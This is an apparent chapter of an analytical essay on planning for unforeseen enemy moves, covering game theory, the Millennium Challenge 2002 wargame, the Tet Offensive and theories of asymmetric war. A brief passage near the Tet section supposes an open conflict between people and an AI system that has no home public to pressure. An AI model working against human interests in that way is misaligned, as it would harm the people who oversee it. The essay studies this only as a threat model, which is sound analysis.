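An army has a river behind it, with one bridge across. The enemy can advance or stay put. If it stays put, both sides get 0. If it advances and the army retreats, the enemy gains 2 and the army loses 2. If they fight, each loses 5. The army would rather retreat than fight, so the enemy advances. But if the army burns the bridge first, it can't retreat, so the enemy can expect a fight and stays put. By giving up its option to retreat, the army gets 0 instead of −2.

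Blue could never gain this way, because giving up an option in a zero-sum game can't raise the result a player can guarantee. The burned bridge works because both sides lose from a fight, and only if the enemy sees the fire, whereas Z does the most damage while Blue doesn't know about it.

A theorist can model burning the bridge as an extra stage before the battle, and the enlarged game is easy to solve. Treating a conflict as one larger game therefore handles commitments well, provided that someone has thought of the commitment and can estimate the value of each outcome.

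### Planning without a full list

A historian can always describe a war afterward as one larger game that contains every move the two sides made. But nobody can solve that game before the war, because nobody can list the moves in advance.

Adding a column labeled "anything else" doesn't fix this, because Blue would have to fill in the numbers, and those numbers determine how Blue should play. If the unknown move is Z, Blue should play A one time in six. If it is the mirror image of Z, with payoffs of 2 against A and −2 against B, Blue should play A five times in six. If Blue has to guard against both, the most it can guarantee by mixing A and B is 0.

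Holding something in reserve can help. If Blue has a third action, C, that yields 1 whatever Red does, a program that solved the original game would have no reason to play it, since A and B each yield at least 1 against both X and Y. A Blue that knew about Z alone wouldn't need C either, because it could guarantee 4/3. But a Blue that doesn't know which way the surprise will go can guarantee 1 by playing C, and no other choice guarantees as much. Troops kept out of the battle and spare generators likewise look wasteful in a model that contains only the known moves.

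If Blue holds C in reserve, playing it a tenth of the time and its old mix otherwise, it loses a tenth of a point when Red keeps to X and Y, and gains a tenth of a point when Red plays Z. Blue can expect to gain on average only if it thinks Red is more likely than not to play Z, although a Blue that mainly wants to avoid disaster would keep a reserve even if it thought Z less likely. No real reserve works equally well whatever the enemy does, because the enemy may find a way to attack it.

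Choosing actions that can be reversed also helps. Suppose Red plays Z from the third round of a ten-round contest onward. If Blue can change its mix after seeing Z once, it loses the 4/3 for ignorance only once. A Blue locked into its first plan loses 4/3 in each of the eight rounds in which Red plays Z, or about 10.7 in total. An army that has sent all its fuel to one front is locked in the same way.

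People can take surprises into account without describing them. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add an outcome that means "none of the above" and let the decision-maker give it a probability and a value, according to how much she fears or welcomes the unknown. In their example, a patient may bet that a newly approved drug is more likely to work than an old one but still take the old one, because she thinks the new one is more likely to have unknown side effects. A commander could prefer a familiar plan to a new one that looks better for the same reason.

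This model could treat an enemy's unlisted move as an unforeseen consequence of one's own action. Karni and Vierø leave the discovery of new actions to later work, so a commander can't use the model to decide how much to count on inventing a reply. In the model, a discovery can also make people think that either more or less remains unknown. Explorers who charted an unknown region left fewer to find, but the discovery of the structure of DNA showed biologists how much more they had to learn. After meeting Z, Blue has to judge whether Red has used its only new move or has more to come.

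## What did Millennium Challenge 2002 show?

To find moves they have missed, planners can appoint someone to play the enemy and try to win. The American armed forces did this on a huge scale in summer 2002, in an exercise called Millennium Challenge. In the version most people know, a retired general playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet with missiles and speedboats, and the organizers then brought the ships back and ordered him to lose. People often tell the story to show that a clever opponent who won't play by the rules can beat a richer one with better technology.

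Most of that happened, but it doesn't support the moral. The general broke no rules, and faults in the simulation probably helped him. He also wanted to make moves that the contest wasn't designed for, and the organizers refused to allow them.

Both sides of the dispute left first-hand accounts. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded Red, the enemy side. He recorded what he tried to do and what the organizers told him in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). His report stayed secret for two decades. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request for it and released only part. The organizers gave their side at a press briefing a month after the exercise, transcribed in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002).

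### The plan Blue was testing

Congress ordered the exercise, and Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways for the services to fight together, ran it. According to the opening summary of the command's final report, which the Hoover Institution hosts, the exercise was meant to test whether an American force could carry out "rapid decisive operations" within the decade. These operations were meant to win quickly by attacking the few things an enemy's will and ability to fight depend on, instead of wearing down its whole army.

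Blue, the American side, was to use an "operational net assessment" to list the enemy's options and their consequences before the fighting started, as a game theorist would. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002) describes the assessment as a body of knowledge about the enemy's politics, economy and armed forces that linked possible American actions to their likely effects. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, told reporters that he had once pictured a "smart box" that took in a problem and produced courses of action. By September 2002 he thought the method was nothing without a commander's judgment.

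According to Myers, an analyst at the command, the exercise cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people in 25 places across the United States. Some were troops who would land from real aircraft and ships, while 42 linked computer models simulated the rest of the war. In the scenario, set in 2007, a rogue general controlled the south of a Gulf country and held disputed islands in the Strait of Hormuz. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led Blue's 350 people, and Van Riper led 90 on the opposing side. A team of controllers under Gary Luck, a retired Army general, ran the exercise and decided what each move achieved.

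*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which is based on interviews with most of the senior officers, explains why Van Riper arrived suspicious. In a smaller exercise the year before, the controllers had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried ballistic missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its ideas. When Van Riper objected, he got a promise that the next exercise would be honest and allow free play. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command and had personally chosen Van Riper, repeated the promise in public, saying that Red had "the ability to win here".

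### A legal first strike

Blue opened on 25 July by issuing a declaration with eight conditions for Red to meet by 10 a.m. Washington time on 27 July. According to Zenko, the last condition was surrender. Red tried twice to open talks, without success. The Bush administration had recently announced that it would attack threats before they could strike, and early on 27 July a second group of Blue's amphibious ships came through the strait. Van Riper concluded that war was coming whatever he did, so he attacked first.

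Red fired missiles from launchers on land, commercial ships and aircraft flying low in radio silence, while speedboats loaded with explosives rushed the fleet. Van Riper remembered the whole attack taking five or ten minutes. Blue could overhear very little because couriers carried his most sensitive messages and control towers used flashing lights instead of radio to direct aircraft for takeoff.

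Blue had some warning. On 26 July Red flew a rehearsal over land with about two thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Blue didn't react. Van Riper also quotes a Blue assessment, dated 15 July, that Red was training to hit an important American ship with missiles from the surface and the air at nearly the same time. So the attack was more like the German advance through the Ardennes than the unknown move Z.

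The strike was also within the rules, like the unplanned $150 bet in poker. The simulation contained Red's missiles, aircraft and boats, and calculated the damage they did. The controllers then restored the position from before the strike, which a chess arbiter would not do after a legal move.

### Counting the ships

Accounts differ on how many ships Red sank. Many retellings give 16: a carrier, ten cruisers and five amphibious ships. Zenko gives 19, including the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. The controllers' figure was four, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship.

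The controllers' figure of four is low because they chose it to let the exercise continue, not to estimate the damage. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had judged the condition of each ship, and the controllers listed as fully operational several that he considered out of action. According to Van Riper, they worked backward from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". The two higher figures describe what the attack did in the simulation.

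The difference between 16 and 19 is harder to explain. The naval officer's list separates ships that Red destroyed from ships that it put out of action, and it includes supply ships as well as warships. Counting only destroyed warships would give a lower total than counting every ship that could no longer fight, which may account for the three extra ships. But neither total comes with a list of ships that could confirm this. The naval officer also counted four amphibious ships among the losses, while the other accounts have five.

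### The orders of 29 July

Kernan told Zenko that he had little choice but to refloat the fleet. Real troops were waiting at Fort Bragg, off San Diego and at a training center in the California desert, and had to make their landings. Bringing the ships back wasn't scandalous in itself. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a blog post very critical of Van Riper, points out that an early Red victory followed by a reset is not uncommon in exercises. The organizers learn what they can from the defeat and continue with what they still want to test.

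The exercise director's next actions are harder to defend. On 29 July the director began sending instructions straight to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Under a plan sent that afternoon, Red's air defense units would turn on their radars and absorb the strikes expected from Blue, and the controllers would turn off any units that survived overnight. According to a second message that evening, Blue faced a "real world event", meaning the live landings, and the controllers were adjusting the balance of forces at the landing sites.

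The rules for fighting at night had changed as well. Zenko writes that neither side could start an attack at night. But Van Riper reproduces a message from the early hours of 29 July that allowed Blue's ground forces to start combat and Red's only to defend themselves.

By Zenko's account, when Van Riper complained, Kernan told him that he was playing out of character and that the real enemy would never have done what he did. Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser. From then on the controllers made many of Red's decisions. On 5 August they had Red surrender two of the four disputed islands, because Blue could not assemble a large enough advantage to attack them all. Because Blue's sensors failed to find Red's simulated commander, the controllers scripted his location every day from 5 August until 9 August, when a Blue raid killed him as planned.

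Kernan told reporters in September that the organizers had not preconceived anything. The command's final report, as Zenko quotes it, says that Red's free play was eventually "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". Both statements could be true if the organizers started without a planned result and settled on one during the exercise. Van Riper thought they had done so by 31 July at the latest, when the exercise had more than two weeks left.

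### Moves the controllers refused

Van Riper's strategy had three parts: keeping Blue out of the region, using weapons and methods that Blue could not match, and making it unclear who on the Red side was in charge of what. The controllers blocked something in each part.

| What Red wanted to do | Reason the organizers gave |
|---|---|
| Lay mines, and fire missiles from unidentified merchant ships, while Blue's forces were still arriving | Blue could not revise its operations order before the official start, and the controllers wanted to begin with it unchanged |
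| Hide whether Red's commander was still obeying his government | Blue had too few people from civilian agencies to deal with the problem, and they had real jobs to do |
| Shoot down a civilian airliner that was flying for Blue | The computer handling Blue's deployment was short of memory, so nobody could stop or change the run |
| Start major attacks at night | There weren't enough staff to run the simulation around the clock |
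| Use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland (request of 29 July) | It didn't fit the personality written for Red's commander |
| Use chemical weapons (request of 1 August) | Blue's response would have needed a higher security classification than the exercise had |
| Fire on transport aircraft during the landings | The live landings had to go ahead while the troops and aircraft were available |

Only the first refusal of chemical weapons was based on a claim about how the enemy would behave, and Van Riper disputed it. He said the personality he was using came from work labeled "World Class Adversary", which included a readiness to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded. Cash told reporters that the command had put considerable effort into creating the character and that some of what Van Riper wanted to use made no sense for it. The other reasons concern staff, computers, secrecy and schedules,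 which were real limits on the exercise but would not have applied to an actual enemy.

The exercise also closed off negotiation. Red's commander, Van Riper, offered cease-fires and a regional solution to the dispute over sea mines, and Red's government offered to arrange a withdrawal from the islands. Blue rejected every offer. Van Riper accepted that the organizers could not let talks succeed, since a settlement would have left Blue with no war in which to test its ideas. But he objected that Blue would not even begin talks, if only to disguise its intentions. In a real crisis either government could settle, and a force trained only in exercises like this one would have no practice in recognizing a serious offer.

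The controllers did allow some unusual moves, but these had almost no effect because the exercise didn't simulate their consequences. Van Riper counted 13 successful terrorist attacks by Red's allies around the region and saw no sign that Blue had noticed them. The controllers hadn't worked out the effects of most of these attacks, so those attacks had no measurable result. Blue benefited from the same gap when it destroyed three radio and television stations and barred two role-players acting as hostile journalists from its press conferences. Van Riper expected the Arab world to react angrily to that, but the exercise had no independent press to report it and no simulated public to respond.

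### The organizers' case

Kernan's main argument was that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. An exercise trains troops in methods they already use and measures them against known standards. An experiment tests a hypothesis, so the organizers have to create the conditions the test needs. DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, an official article written before the event, reports that Kernan was already stressing that it was an experiment and that he expected some of the ideas to fail.

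Cash made a similar point about the desert training center he had once commanded. The officer who leads the enemy force there can think freely but not act freely, because his job is to create the situation other soldiers need to train in. Cash also distinguished an opposing force, which fights Blue, from a red team, which attacks the ideas behind Blue's plan from the first draft onward. He thought Van Riper had treated the two as the same.

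Live troops made the constraints much tighter. The services were already fighting in Afghanistan, and Kernan had the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If Red had spread a long-lasting chemical agent on the landing area, a real commander would have waited for it to clear or landed somewhere else. Kernan could do neither, because the aircraft would leave and there were few other places in the United States where the troops could train, so he ruled the attack out. Kernan said Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things", which no real enemy could have been sure of.

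That complaint is only partly fair. Kernan said in the same briefing that Van Riper hadn't been told about some of the constraints, and Van Riper says the organizers had cut his computers off from Blue's data. Blue's declaration also gave him a deadline, which was a simpler way to guess when the fighting would start.

Kernan's account of the naval battle does the most to undermine the popular version. The real ships in the exercise had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast to avoid commercial traffic. When they entered those lanes, the simulation moved their digital counterparts to match. Blue's fleet, which would normally have stayed over the horizon, was suddenly within sight of Red's shore, and Kernan said Red attacked at about that time. The organizers had also switched off some models of the ships' self-defense systems because the simulated weapons kept attacking civilian aircraft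 and ships.

A fleet in the wrong place with some of its defenses off would lose more ships, but nobody has shown how many more. Kernan said only that the missing defenses might explain the losses to cruise missiles, and that he hadn't yet been able to assess what happened. Readers disagree about whether the final report attributes the losses to the simulation. Naval Gazing found no such explanation in the report's 752 pages, but other accounts cite the report as their source for it.

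The retired naval officer did check the effect of one fault. After the battle, the organizers discovered that some of Blue's missiles had been unable to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. He removed every hit by an air-launched missile from his list and found that Blue would have lost one ship fewer, the cruiser *Antietam*, so the fault mattered little. But he didn't test what would have happened with the fleet back over the horizon or with the defenses that the organizers had switched off turned on, so his check doesn't answer Kernan's objection.

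Naval Gazing also reports a third explanation from the naval analyst Stuart Slade, who says that Van Riper cheated by inventing forces and that his small boats would have sunk under the weight of their missiles. The blog describes this explanation as slightly less plausible than the alternatives. It also fits poorly with Van Riper's statement that the organizers made Red document every capability in detail before the exercise began.

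The simulation also had errors that favored Blue. Blue had weapons that the Pentagon didn't expect to field until well after 2007, including an airborne laser. By Van Riper's count, Blue's ships fired 117 interceptors against ballistic missiles, 67 more than would have existed even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. He concluded that nobody should draw any lesson from Blue's success in missile defense. The same caution applies to his own success against Blue's fleet.

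### Who decides what a move achieves

In any wargame, somebody has to decide what happens when one side attacks, and armies have argued about how since the nineteenth century. In the game that Georg von Reisswitz introduced to the Prussian army in 1824, umpires rolled dice and looked up the losses in tables. This method, called *rigid adjudication*, treats both sides alike and can be checked by anyone, but it is slow and cannot resolve an action that the tables leave out. In the 1870s another Prussian officer, Julius von Verdy du Vernois, proposed dropping the dice and tables and letting an experienced umpire decide. This *free adjudication* can deal with any move the umpire understands, but the quality of its results depends on the umpire's knowledge and honesty.

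Millennium Challenge used both fixed rules and umpires' judgment to decide results. Its 42 computer models were a very elaborate set of tables, and the controllers could overrule them. Kernan promised "free play", which gives players latitude in what they do. That differs from free adjudication, which lets umpires decide results at their discretion, and the umpires at Millennium Challenge used that discretion to take away Red's freedom of action.

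The controllers sometimes had good reason to overrule the models, such as when a model put a fleet in sight of an enemy coast because of real shipping lanes. To find out what would have happened, they could have moved the ships back out to sea, estimated how many missiles would have reached them and accepted the result. Instead, they asked how many ships Blue needed to keep the exercise on schedule.

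An umpire can also misjudge a move by assuming that the enemy thinks as he does. When Blue attacked Red's communications network, the controllers' intelligence staff used a computer model to work out the effect. They assumed Red would fall back on cell phones and satellites, which Blue could intercept, but Red had prepared couriers and standing orders for this situation. According to Van Riper, it took detailed briefings to change their minds, although the information was already in Blue's database. Such mistakes can favor either side. Naval Gazing mentions an unconfirmed report that the simulation delivered the couriers' messages as fast as radio would have.

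The same difficulty arises when language models play wargames, because the umpire alone, whether human or machine, decides how much a strange move is worth.

### How much the first strike proves

The exercise is weak evidence that a real American fleet would have sunk in ten minutes, because the ships were too close to shore and some of their defenses were missing. A single battle is also a much smaller sample than the thousands of hands in the poker tests.

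The evidence is stronger that Blue's staff failed to anticipate the attack. Putting the ships near the coast made them easier to hit, but it doesn't explain why the staff missed a strike that Red had rehearsed the day before. Cash conceded that the net assessment, which was supposed to let Blue "see all, know all", had obviously failed. He could see both sides' plans, and before Red attacked he was already wondering why Blue's staff hadn't noticed. Bell, Blue's commander, had sensed that something was coming, which Cash attributed to experience and constant discussion with other commanders.

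The organizers acted on some of this. By September Kernan recommended adopting only two of the four main ideas, and said the net assessment and the style of operations built on it needed more work. Zenko reports that other officials had been telling the press that all 11 major concepts had passed. Bell said everyone had learned from the defeat, and he estimated that he later set up at least 20 red teams in Europe and Korea.

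Blue's final victory illustrates the weak claim well. Blue won because the controllers decided which moves Red could make and what those moves achieved, so we can infer very little from the result about how Blue would have done in a war. Myers nevertheless reported that most participants judged the exercise a success in assessing whether American forces could carry out rapid decisive operations. He concluded that the forces couldn't yet do so on the scale they wanted, but would be able to within the decade if the Pentagon followed the command's recommendations.

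Red's victory bears on the weak claim because it shows that a plan based on predicting the enemy can fail even against moves that the planners have listed. People usually suppose that it shows what happens when an opponent leaves the game, but the strike was a legal move that the computers could score. The exercise didn't test whether Blue would have done worse against the moves that the controllers refused.

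The exercise offers even less support for the strong claim. Van Riper had spent his career in the armed forces he was fighting, and he designed Red's communications around American strengths that had been visible since 1990. Knowing Blue so well helped the weaker side win, but a stronger side could study its opponent just as closely. Both commanders were also human, so the contest didn't test whether people are better than machines at thinking of moves that aren't on the list.

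Kernan said he would rather run such experiments entirely in simulation, where the organizers can stop, go back and try again until they have enough data. A program does something similar in self-play. A thousand repetitions with the fleet over the horizon and its defenses working would give a far better estimate of how many ships Red could sink. But Blue couldn't learn from them what to expect if it accepted Red's cease-fire or lost the support of the region, unless somebody had first decided the consequences of each.

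## How can a side lose the battles and win the war?

Millennium Challenge had no simulated public, so neither side could win by making the other's voters tire of the war. In the Vietnam War, American voters mattered more than most of the battles. Smithsonian Magazine calls the Tet Offensive of 1968 "a battlefield defeat that ultimately yielded victory". Communist forces attacked most of South Vietnam's cities at the end of January, but they lost tens of thousands of people and failed to keep any of the cities. Two months later President Lyndon Johnson cut back the bombing of North Vietnam and announced that he would not run for re-election.

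The North Vietnamese leaders' plans for Tet suggest that they had a goal other than changing the game, although people who cite Tet as an example of a weaker side doing so often assume it was deliberate.

### The plan for an uprising

American combat troops had been fighting since 1965 to keep South Vietnam's government in Saigon in power. They fought the Viet Cong, who were southern communists, and the army of communist North Vietnam. By 1967 the North's leaders disagreed about how to win. Le Duan, who controlled strategy, believed the South was ripe for rebellion, according to HistoryNet. General Vo Nguyen Giap doubted it and argued in party publications for a long struggle.

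Le Duan's view prevailed. The CIA's *Communist Preparations for the Tet Offensive in Retrospect* (1968) describes a party central committee resolution calling for a "general offensive" and a "general uprising" to prepare the way for a communist-dominated coalition government. History Today's *The Tide Turns in Vietnam* explains that Le Duan expected people to rally to the attackers once they saw which side history favored. If the Saigon government fell, the Americans would have nobody left to defend. Another resolution, quoted in Vietnam's National Defence Journal (2018), ordered continuous attacks "for the sake of ultimate victory".

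The plan did include moving the fighting from the countryside to the cities. In the first phase, according to Texas Tech University's *Hanoi's Plan*, communist forces would draw American units into battles in remote areas. On the night of 20 January, North Vietnamese troops began shelling the American base at Khe Sanh, in the far northwest. The units attacking the cities would then try to slip past the main American forces and hit places guarded mostly by South Vietnamese soldiers.

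### What the attackers lost

*The Tet Offensive* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history, lists attacks on 36 of South Vietnam's 44 province capitals, 72 of its 245 district towns, five of its six largest self-governing cities, and 23 airfields and bases. The scale surprised the Americans, although their intelligence had predicted a major buildup.

The Tet attacks were due before dawn on 31 January, but they went wrong from the start. In *The myths of the Tet Offensive*, Moïse checks popular accounts against American records. He finds that attackers hit Da Nang, Pleiku and several other cities a day early, so the units attacking Saigon lost much of their surprise. Other units struck a day or more late. Two units had orders to storm the American embassy in Saigon, but only the smaller one arrived.

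The uprising never came, but on 21 February the communist headquarters for the South judged that Saigon's army was deteriorating and ordered its forces to keep up the pressure. Moïse thinks this sort of optimism turned a defeat into a disaster, because the attackers spent months pursuing a victory they couldn't win.

The American command estimated that 45,000 of the enemy had died by the end of February, including 5,000 civilians and 5,000 members of the Viet Cong's political organization. The other 35,000 were about 14 percent of the communist forces in the South, based on the command's corrected estimate of their strength before Tet. Nobody could count the dead reliably, but Moïse doubts that the figure is too low.

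American losses were also heavier than people often remember. In February, 2,124 Americans died in action, compared with a monthly average of about 780 in 1967. In May, 2,169 died, the most in any month of the war. A popular comparison of 45,000 enemy dead with 1,001 Americans includes enemy losses up to 29 February but American deaths only up to 11 February.

The Viet Cong survived the Tet Offensive, although many American officers later claimed it had destroyed them. American intelligence estimated in October 1968 that Viet Cong units still included about 150,000 southerners. Monthly American deaths in action exceeded 1,000 in twelve of the eighteen months from January 1968, but in only one month before then.

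### How the Americans kept score

The United States was fighting a war of attrition in Vietnam, hoping to kill more of the enemy than the enemy could bear to lose, so it used estimates of enemy strength to keep score. In August 1967 Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, the command's intelligence chief, directed that the figure for combat strength "must take a steady and significant downward trend". He said he was convinced this reflected the enemy's true condition. The controllers of Millennium Challenge also chose a number to suit their purpose, but they did so knowingly when they decided how many ships Blue had left.

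The published estimates fell. On 21 November 1967 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, told the National Press Club in Washington that "the enemy's hopes are bankrupt". Yet American combat deaths had risen from an average of 417 a month in 1966 to about 780 in 1967, which is hard to reconcile with a weakening enemy. Ten weeks after the speech, the enemy attacked most of South Vietnam's province capitals.

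Moïse argues that this contrast, not exaggerated reporting, undermined support for the war. He says that even after their February losses the communists were considerably stronger than the command had claimed in January. The command later conceded that it had left about 24,000 people out of its January estimate, but it thought 35,000 had died, so the admitted figures alone don't establish his claim. Moïse suspects that the true undercount was much larger. His explanation doesn't depend on that, because the attacks themselves showed that Westmoreland had badly misjudged what the enemy could still do.

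### From the troop request to the speech of 31 March

On 28 February General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended sending 205,000 more men. This would have required a call-up, according to a list of questions about the decision published online by the LBJ Library (2025). One of the questions is why the recommendation had initially upset Johnson, and the possible reasons listed are the size of the request, the way Wheeler presented it, opposition in the Defense Department and leaks.

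Johnson asked Clark Clifford, his incoming defense secretary, to review the request. Clifford leaned against it, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's web page. On 10 March the New York Times reported the request and the division within the administration. Johnson refused the full request and sent about 40,000 men. In his speech of 31 March he limited the bombing of North Vietnam to its southern part and withdrew from the presidential race.

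The search for a settlement began before Tet. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume VI, Vietnam, January–August 1968* describes "continuing efforts" to find a negotiated end to the war, with contacts through Romania, Norway and the Vatican.

Johnson did not ease the military pressure either. American aircraft dropped 47 percent more bombs on Indochina in the year after Tet than in the year before. The tonnage fell by 15 percent in North Vietnam but rose by 64 percent in the South and by 94 percent in southern Laos. American troop numbers kept rising until April 1969.

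Tet helped cap the number of troops Johnson would send. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Tet 1968* (2012) goes further, saying the American objective changed from winning the war to finding a face-saving way out. But the last American combat forces didn't leave until 1973, and Saigon didn't fall until 1975, so Hanoi's forces had to survive years of heavy fighting before they benefited much from the political change of 1968.

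### Did the press do it?

Many American officers blamed reporters for describing a victory as a defeat. They usually cite *Big Story*, a long study by the journalist Peter Braestrup, who concluded that the press quickly came to treat Tet as a disaster for the allied armies.

Moïse went through the news reports that Braestrup quotes and found hardly any that clearly called Tet a communist military victory. Several called it a communist defeat. Walter Cronkite, the anchor of CBS News, told viewers on 14 February that the Viet Cong had "suffered a military defeat". Two weeks later, in a gloomy special report that people still remember, he said the referees of history might call the battle a draw. Moïse points out that viewers would not have found this shockingly negative if other reporters had already been announcing an American defeat.

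Some generals were privately gloomier than the press. Westmoreland cabled Wheeler on 12 February that he "desperately" needed reinforcements. His chief of staff set up a small team to consider using nuclear weapons if another offensive led to a catastrophe.

This clears reporters of Braestrup's charge, but it doesn't show how much their work affected opinion. According to Smithsonian Magazine, scenes of the carnage, especially at the embassy, severely damaged confidence in Johnson's policies. Accurate pictures can do that as well as misleading ones. But frustrated voters were already criticizing Johnson. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, many Americans had turned pessimistic about the war by 1967, when deaths in action were running at nearly twice the previous year's rate. The coverage of Tet may have sped up a loss of support that had already begun.

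### Was American opinion the target?

Giap never wrote that Hanoi was ready to surrender until Cronkite called Tet an American defeat, although in a story that circulates online he admits this in a memoir. Cronkite didn't call Tet an American defeat either.

Hanoi's orders are better evidence of what its leaders wanted. Both the resolution that the CIA describes and the directive of 21 February concern the collapse of Saigon's army and government. The directive mentions falling morale among American troops, but the long passages that Moïse reproduces do not mention American voters. If the offensive had worked as planned, the voters' opinion would hardly have mattered.

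Still, the communist leaders knew that a long war would strain American politics. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), the political scientist Andrew Mack notes that Giap and Mao Zedong had both written about wearing down an enemy at home as well as in the field. By 1969 Hanoi was relying on that strain. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Arreguín-Toft quotes the historian George Herring's account of how North Vietnam reduced the fighting and waited for American opinion to force President Nixon to withdraw.

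So the change of contest in early 1968 was partly luck. Hanoi's general strategy allowed for it, but this offensive had its greatest effect away from its planners' main target. It is as if Red, in the earlier example, had played X and found that it worked like Z. A side can benefit from a move it didn't think of, so a successful surprise is weak evidence that the winner was more inventive.

### Unequal stakes

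France, Britain and the United States all gave up wars against much weaker opponents in the decades after 1945. Mack's explanation starts from the fact that the insurgents could not invade the stronger country, whose troops were already in theirs. The war was total for the insurgents, because their survival was at stake, but limited for the stronger country, where it had to compete for money and support with the other priorities of the government and voters.

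At the peak of the ground war, American troops in Vietnam made up less than a quarter of one percent of the American population. The United States had the people and money to send far more, but politics prevented it. The insurgents could therefore win without destroying the American army, as long as they kept fighting and made the war increasingly hard for the United States to sustain.

In Mack's account, the stronger side has a military problem and a political one, and easing either makes the other worse. If it spreads its troops out to hold territory, small groups become easy to attack, but if it concentrates them, it leaves other places unguarded. Sending more troops fixes this but requires more conscripts and higher taxes, so more people at home question whether the war is worth it. If it brings troops home to quiet the critics, it again has too few in the field. Mack expected the same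 political pressure to work for insurgents who used no violence.

A battle can matter more for its effect at home than for the forces it destroys. In 1954 France lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu and, with it, the will to continue the war, though the battle involved only 3 percent of its troops in Indochina. In Algeria the French army won the battle for the capital by crushing the rebel network there, but its use of torture turned many people in France against the war. France gave up Algeria in 1962.

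Mack argued that this can work against dictatorships as well as democracies, because a long limited war divides the ruling elite even where the public has no say. The obvious counterexamples were the Soviet Union, which crushed Hungary's uprising in 1956 and occupied Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the Portuguese dictatorship, which was still fighting to keep its African colonies when he wrote. After he finished the article, officers overthrew the Portuguese government in spring 1974, and Portugal then gave up the colonies. That fits his argument well, though it is only one case.

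A side that loses the battles can win the war this way only if its opponent has limited stakes and people at home who can make it stop fighting. A country fighting for its survival doesn't have limited stakes, and an AI system might have no home public or rival elite to satisfy. The Tet Offensive therefore gives little support to the strong claim that an open conflict would protect people against an AI system.

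### Unequal wars since 1800

Arreguín-Toft agrees that politics at home can defeat a strong country, but he thinks Mack fails to explain when it will. If a large gap in power makes a country care less about winning, the weak should win about equally often whenever the gap is equally large, but they have won more often over time. He also points out that strong countries sometimes care deeply about distant wars, as the United States did once it saw Vietnam as a test of its credibility.

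He listed 197 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. He measured power by multiplying each side's population by the size of its armed forces, and then halving the stronger side's result to allow for its other commitments. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and armed forces of 2.5 million, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and armed forces of 256,000. By this measure the United States was about 50 times as powerful.

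Arreguín-Toft then compared the strategies. A *direct* approach tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight by attacking or holding off its forces. An *indirect* approach tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. A weak defender does this through guerrilla war, and a strong attacker does it through what he calls "barbarism", which covers the systematic killing of civilians, the use of banned weapons, and bombing that continues to kill civilians after its military value is in serious doubt.

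When both sides use the same kind of approach, he expects the stronger to win quickly because nothing blunts its advantage. When the approaches differ, the war drags on and political pressure builds up at home. All four combinations occurred in Vietnam:

| American approach | Communist approach | Example | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | Battles between regular units, 1965–69 | United States |
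| Direct | Indirect | Sweeps to find and destroy guerrillas | Viet Cong |
| Indirect | Direct | Bombing of North Vietnam against its air defenses, 1965–68 | North Vietnam |
| Indirect | Indirect | Phoenix, a program to kill Viet Cong leaders | United States |

Across the whole list, the strong side won 76 percent of the wars in which the two sides' approaches matched, while the weak side won 63 percent of those in which they differed. The wars with differing approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years compared with 2.69.

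### How far to trust the count

The second percentage comes from only 22 wars, and the weak side won 14 of them. If a historian reclassified three of those 14 as victories for the strong side, the rate would fall to 50%.

Arreguín-Toft also had to assign each war a single pair of approaches, which is difficult for a war like Vietnam. He writes in a footnote that he coded it as a war of differing approaches, but his appendix lists it as a war of matching ones. Correcting the appendix would barely change the result, with the weaker side winning 15 of the 23 wars of differing approaches. It matters more that the appendix also lists France's defeats in Indochina and Algeria and the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan as wars of matching approaches. These are some of the best-known guerrilla successes, and the dataset counts them as exceptions to the theory.

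Arreguín-Toft also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, which raises the weak side's share of wins. The Korean War counts as such a loss, although it ended near the line where it began. A side that is weak by his measure may also have the better army. His list counts Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 and Israel's over its neighbors in 1967 as wins for the weaker side, and both were conventional wars.

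The wars on the list aren't a fair sample of all conflicts between strong and weak. The list includes only wars with about 1,000 or more battle deaths a year, so a weak country that gave in without a fight doesn't appear. Many colonial wars left no record of the strategies used. Weak sides also don't choose their strategies at random. Guerrillas need a refuge and a population willing to feed and hide them, and weak sides that have both may do better whatever strategy they use.

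Foreign help is another possible explanation, since an insurgency with a powerful supplier is less weak than its own population and army suggest. Arreguín-Toft tested this using the separate phases of each war. Even without outside noncombat support, weak sides were three times as likely to win a phase in which the two sides' approaches differed as one in which they matched, so foreign help probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. But it can't be completely separated from strategy, because he says guerrillas can take refuge across a friendly country's border.

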